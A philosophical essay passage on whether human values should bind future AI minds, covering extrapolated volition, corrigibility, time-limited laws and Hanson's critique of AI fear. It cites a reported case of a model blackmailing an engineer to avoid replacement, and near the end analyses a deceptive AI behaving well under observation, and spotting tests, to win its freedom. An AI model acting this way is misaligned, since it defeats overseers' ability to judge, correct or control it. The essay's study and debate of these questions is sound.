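The last memoir resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, and would act on whatever we would then agree on. Human values would shape later minds without committing them to humans' current opinions.

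Conitzer doubts that the question always has an answer, because an ant that could understand a spaceship would hardly be an ant any more. This doubt is less serious when something new serves an old desire. The doctor's great-grandmother may never have heard of antibiotics, but we can sensibly say she would have wanted them, because she wanted her children to live. It is harder to say what she would have wanted if she could have copied herself a thousand times.

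Extrapolation also raises the question of whose wishes count. Carlsmith observes that, from Lewis's standpoint, it merely hands the influence to the natural preferences of the present generation. Eight billion people might then decide how trillions of later minds will live, through a machine's improved version of their wishes. If the machine extrapolated once and enforced the result forever, it would still fix values in place.

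MacAskill would prefer an AI that is uncertain about ethics and wants to do whatever is in fact good to one that wants the particular things on somebody's list. He thinks this is easier to achieve, because a somewhat mistaken way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, whereas a mind with somewhat mistaken moral views is more likely to protect them. He doesn't expect companies to build such an AI, because they will want their products to be predictable and uncontroversial. It would also be hard to make corrigible, since its own moral reasoning may lead it to conclude that a particular correction is wrong.

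### Whether later minds might know better

A mind like that could go beyond what any human now believes. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that some superintelligences might become ethical even if nobody had set out to make them so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can write out a complicated goal completely in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't say whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper.
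2. So a superintelligence with a complicated goal has to learn what the goal is.
3. It can do this only by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. The goal also has to fit with the goals of its later selves, since it plans for the future.
5. Software can be copied and divided, so there is no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants, or between itself and the humans who designed it.
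6. So it will try to make its goal fit with everybody's goals, which is much what ethical reasoning is.

Such a machine would consider why its designers wanted paperclips, and would see that paperclips are useless if everyone who might use them is dead. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them have to be true. (Six independent steps, each 82 per cent likely, would give about the same figure.) He also admits that the argument doesn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising the number of objects of one precise shape and alloy.

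The fifth step seems the weakest. It may be unclear whether a machine that can copy itself is the same individual as its copy, but the machine clearly isn't the doctor. It may need to learn about its designers' goals to interpret its own, but it needn't come to care about the designers, just as a lawyer can study what a contract's drafters meant without coming to care about them.

In an essay for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that we could have reason to fear later minds even if Kantians are right that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. People who worry about AI usually side with Hume, who thought that desires are beyond rational criticism, and assume that if Kant were right there would be nothing to fear. But every rational agent wants knowledge, Mulgan argues, and minds that came to understand the universe far better than we do might discover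 a God or a cosmic purpose to which human beings are irrelevant.

This also affects attempts to shape a superintelligence's values. Mulgan argues that a superintelligence can be *reliably* friendly only if it understands firsthand what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, which only a rational agent can do. But if Kant is right, rational agents' values will converge, whatever their makers intended. In trying to build a friendly superintelligence, we might therefore build one whose reasoning leads it to stop being friendly, and end up worse off than if we hadn't tried.

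Mulgan's scenario is only a possibility, and he gives no reason to think it more likely than a cosmic purpose that includes us. But anyone who hopes later minds will correct our moral mistakes has to accept that they might go beyond the ones we want corrected.

### Authority in both directions

Suppose that value is relative to valuers, as subjectivists think. Then human values have no special authority over later minds:

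1. A value gives reasons only to those who hold it, or who would hold it if they were informed and coherent.
2. Some later minds may not hold human values, and wouldn't even then.
3. So human values give those minds no reason to do anything.
4. By the same reasoning, their values give us no reason to do anything.

The two sides can persuade each other only where they already want some of the same things. Where they don't, they can bargain or use force. In the kind of bargain MacAskill describes, people could pay an AI for its work and leave it attractive ways to spend its time and money, while other AI systems stood ready to oppose any attempt to seize power. The AI would then have less to gain by taking over, whether or not it agreed with us about anything.

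The argument doesn't imply that humans do wrong by their own standards when they bind other minds. A subjectivist who loves her children has good reason to build machines that will protect them. Her values may also give her reasons for restraint. Carlsmith points out that respect for other people's boundaries and tolerance of those unlike ourselves are human values too.

No one can bargain with a mind that doesn't exist yet, so its makers decide alone. If they make a mind that shares their values, those values will give it reasons because they have become its own. This is convenient for the makers, but it would be equally convenient for the dictator with his happy copies. A subjectivist who objects to the copies must appeal to her own values.

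If value isn't relative, any values that bind a mind do so because they are correct. The fact that humans hold certain values, or that the most intelligent beings in the galaxy do, therefore doesn't show that those values should bind anyone. Human values might still be correct, or close to it.

Conitzer thinks that someone who believes in objective moral facts may feel more comfortable with a superintelligence in control, since it is more likely than we are to discover what is right. It would also have to be inclined to *do* what is right. He asks whether we would be willing to let humanity gradually go extinct if filling the universe with a society of lizards turned out to be the right thing to do.

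Even a moral realist may conclude that humans and later minds have to bargain, because it could be objectively true that everyone has reason to give some priority to their own family or kind. Humans and later minds would then be right to favour different things, much as two mothers can each be right to put their own child first.

Fixing the values of later minds is the hardest kind of binding to defend on either view. For a subjectivist, it means using force on minds that can't answer because they don't yet exist, while a realist who supports it is betting that we have already got everything important right.

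### House rules for the universe

Before asking whether our norms should bind the minds we make, we might ask whether the norms of stronger minds that already exist bind us. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there probably is a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, whoever is running the simulation if we live in one, or a god. If they have norms, Bostrom thinks we have reason to build superintelligence that will respect them.

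Part of the reason is prudence, because such beings could affect what happens to us. Bostrom also lists three kinds of moral reason:

- Constitutive: the norms of the host, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- Derivative: we might owe the host ordinary consideration. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you should probably leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.
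- Epistemic: if there are independent moral truths, beings who know vastly more than we do about nearly everything else may well know more about these too.

However, nobody knows what the norms are. The passengers in the sleeping compartment have said they want the window open, but the host, if it exists, has said nothing that we can identify. Bostrom suggests several ways the host might weigh different civilisations, including one vote for each person, one for each joule of free energy, or extra votes for whoever came first. These would lead to very different instructions. He says we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us, but until we know more, it is hard to see what else we could go by.

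His analogies also support human norms to some extent. He says a visitor should follow the rules of the house even when they seem odd. If so, a stronger mind that arrives in the valley has some reason to follow the valley's rules. But house rules govern conduct, not belief. A host can ask a guest to take off his shoes, but can't tell him what he or his grandchildren should believe. A mind we make is also more like a child of the house than a guest, since it never chose to come. We expect children to keep the rules while they are growing up, and then to have a say in them.

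### Fear of machines and fear of the future

People who want to bind later minds are often afraid of them. Robin Hanson thinks much of this fear is misplaced. He argues that people treat AIs as alien and hostile partly because they are prejudiced against metal minds, and partly because they fear change, a fear that grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

Hanson defends this by comparing AIs with our descendants. AIs will come out of our own societies, so they may be more like us than the frightening stories suggest, while our human descendants may be much less like us than we assume. A modern city would horrify a tenth-century monk in many ways, and people a thousand years from now may horrify us just as much. Hardly anyone thinks this entitles us to control what they value. He suspects that if we claim that right over AIs, we are only favouring our own group.

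Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible, but thinks Hanson is pointing to a real discomfort. He thinks some differences, such as a disposition to murder, are good reasons for fear. We restrain humans who have that disposition, and Hanson presumably doesn't want AIs to kill people or overthrow governments either. But *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series* quotes Carlsmith as saying that he is still uneasy about trying to control future humans' values, and that Hanson is right to connect this with controlling AIs' values.

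Hanson's comparison is a good argument against binding later minds to keep the future familiar. If the doctor fears that in three centuries the valley will be full of beings with incomprehensible music and no interest in family life, she has the same fear that the monk might have had about her. But the comparison is a poor argument against limits on violence, because human values usually change slowly, and most of the people who would have been horrified by the changes are dead by the time they happen. A powerful machine with the wrong values could kill people who are alive now.

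Some distrust of AI already rests on evidence rather than prejudice. In tests, AI systems have deceived people and evaded rules they were supposed to follow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in a fictional scenario, one of its models often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. These results don't show that the systems hated anyone or even had values in the full sense, but neither is needed to justify limits on AI.

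### How long a limit should last

If distrust depends on evidence, limits should change as the evidence does. Anthropic's published constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, takes this approach. It asks the models not to undermine human oversight for now, on the grounds that training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without knowing it, and says Anthropic aims to give them more autonomy as trust grows. But it gives no date, and Anthropic, which profits from the models, has a large say in when there is enough trust.

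MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after nineteen years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that this reason wouldn't apply if the present generation were immortal, though he suspects that over long enough periods we ought to treat a person's later self as somebody else. Countries set up the satellite network Intelsat under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms made it easier to get countries other than the United States to join.

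Twenty years would feel like twenty thousand to a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a set number of years. But if the term were twenty years of that machine's experience, the law would expire in about a week. He also warns that people may spend huge resources competing for influence whenever a law comes up for renewal.

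Whether a limit is worth having can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose that without a limit there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units of value, which is an expected loss of 100. If a limit prevents this loss but reduces value by 1 unit a year, it is worth having only if it lasts less than a hundred years. Over twenty years the reduction is 20 units, well below the expected loss, but over ten thousand years it is 10,000.

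This assumes that the danger is over when the limit ends. If the chance of disaster is still 10 per cent after twenty years, the same calculation seems to favour another twenty. After five hundred such renewals people would have given up 10,000, though every decision looked sensible when they made it. Each decision mistakenly counts a postponed loss as a prevented one. Postponement may be worth something, since people get to live in the meantime. Apart from that, a temporary limit is worthwhile only if it makes the danger sufficiently smaller. If twenty years of study reduce the chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls by 90, while people give up 20. If they reduce it only to 9 per cent, the expected loss falls by 10, and people still give up 20.

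Limits can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses in AI development. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause can't last long because competitors will catch up. In the other, governments impose a worldwide moratorium. By the time it is due to end, opinion may have hardened and the agencies that enforce it may have become more powerful. Bostrom worries that we might never build superintelligence. Other people would welcome that outcome, but anyone who defends a limit because it is temporary needs some reason to expect it to end.

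A harder problem is that a deceptive mind could keep the evidence from ever settling whether it is dangerous. A mind that wants its freedom has a reason to behave well while people are watching, whether or not it is harmless. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the clinic's machine is dangerous, and that a dangerous machine has a 10 per cent chance of giving itself away each year. Only about 12 per cent of dangerous machines would get through twenty years undetected, so the chance of releasing one by mistake falls to about 1.2 per cent. If a dangerous machine has only a 1 per cent chance of slipping each year, about 82 per cent would get through. The chance of a mistaken release then falls only to about 8.2 per cent, so waiting saves 18 but loses 20. If a dangerous machine never slips, people in the valley learn nothing from its good behaviour, however long they watch.

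Besides observing a machine's behaviour, researchers may learn to examine its inner workings, or to test it in situations that it can't distinguish from real ones. The valley could also extend the machine's freedom in small steps, so that early mistakes do little harm. It might let the machine prescribe ordinary painkillers before it prescribes morphine. But a deceptive machine willing to wait could behave perfectly at each step, and a much stronger mind might recognise any test that humans could devise.

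If nobody could ever tell whether the mind was harmless, these numbers wouldn't support a permanent limit. They would if the possible loss were a million, which would make the expected loss 100,000, but not making the mind would avoid a danger that size with the least loss. The 1 a year counted against the limit may also leave something out. A harmless machine that nobody could ever clear could never earn its release, and if it has moral status, its makers would wrong it for as long as they kept the limit.
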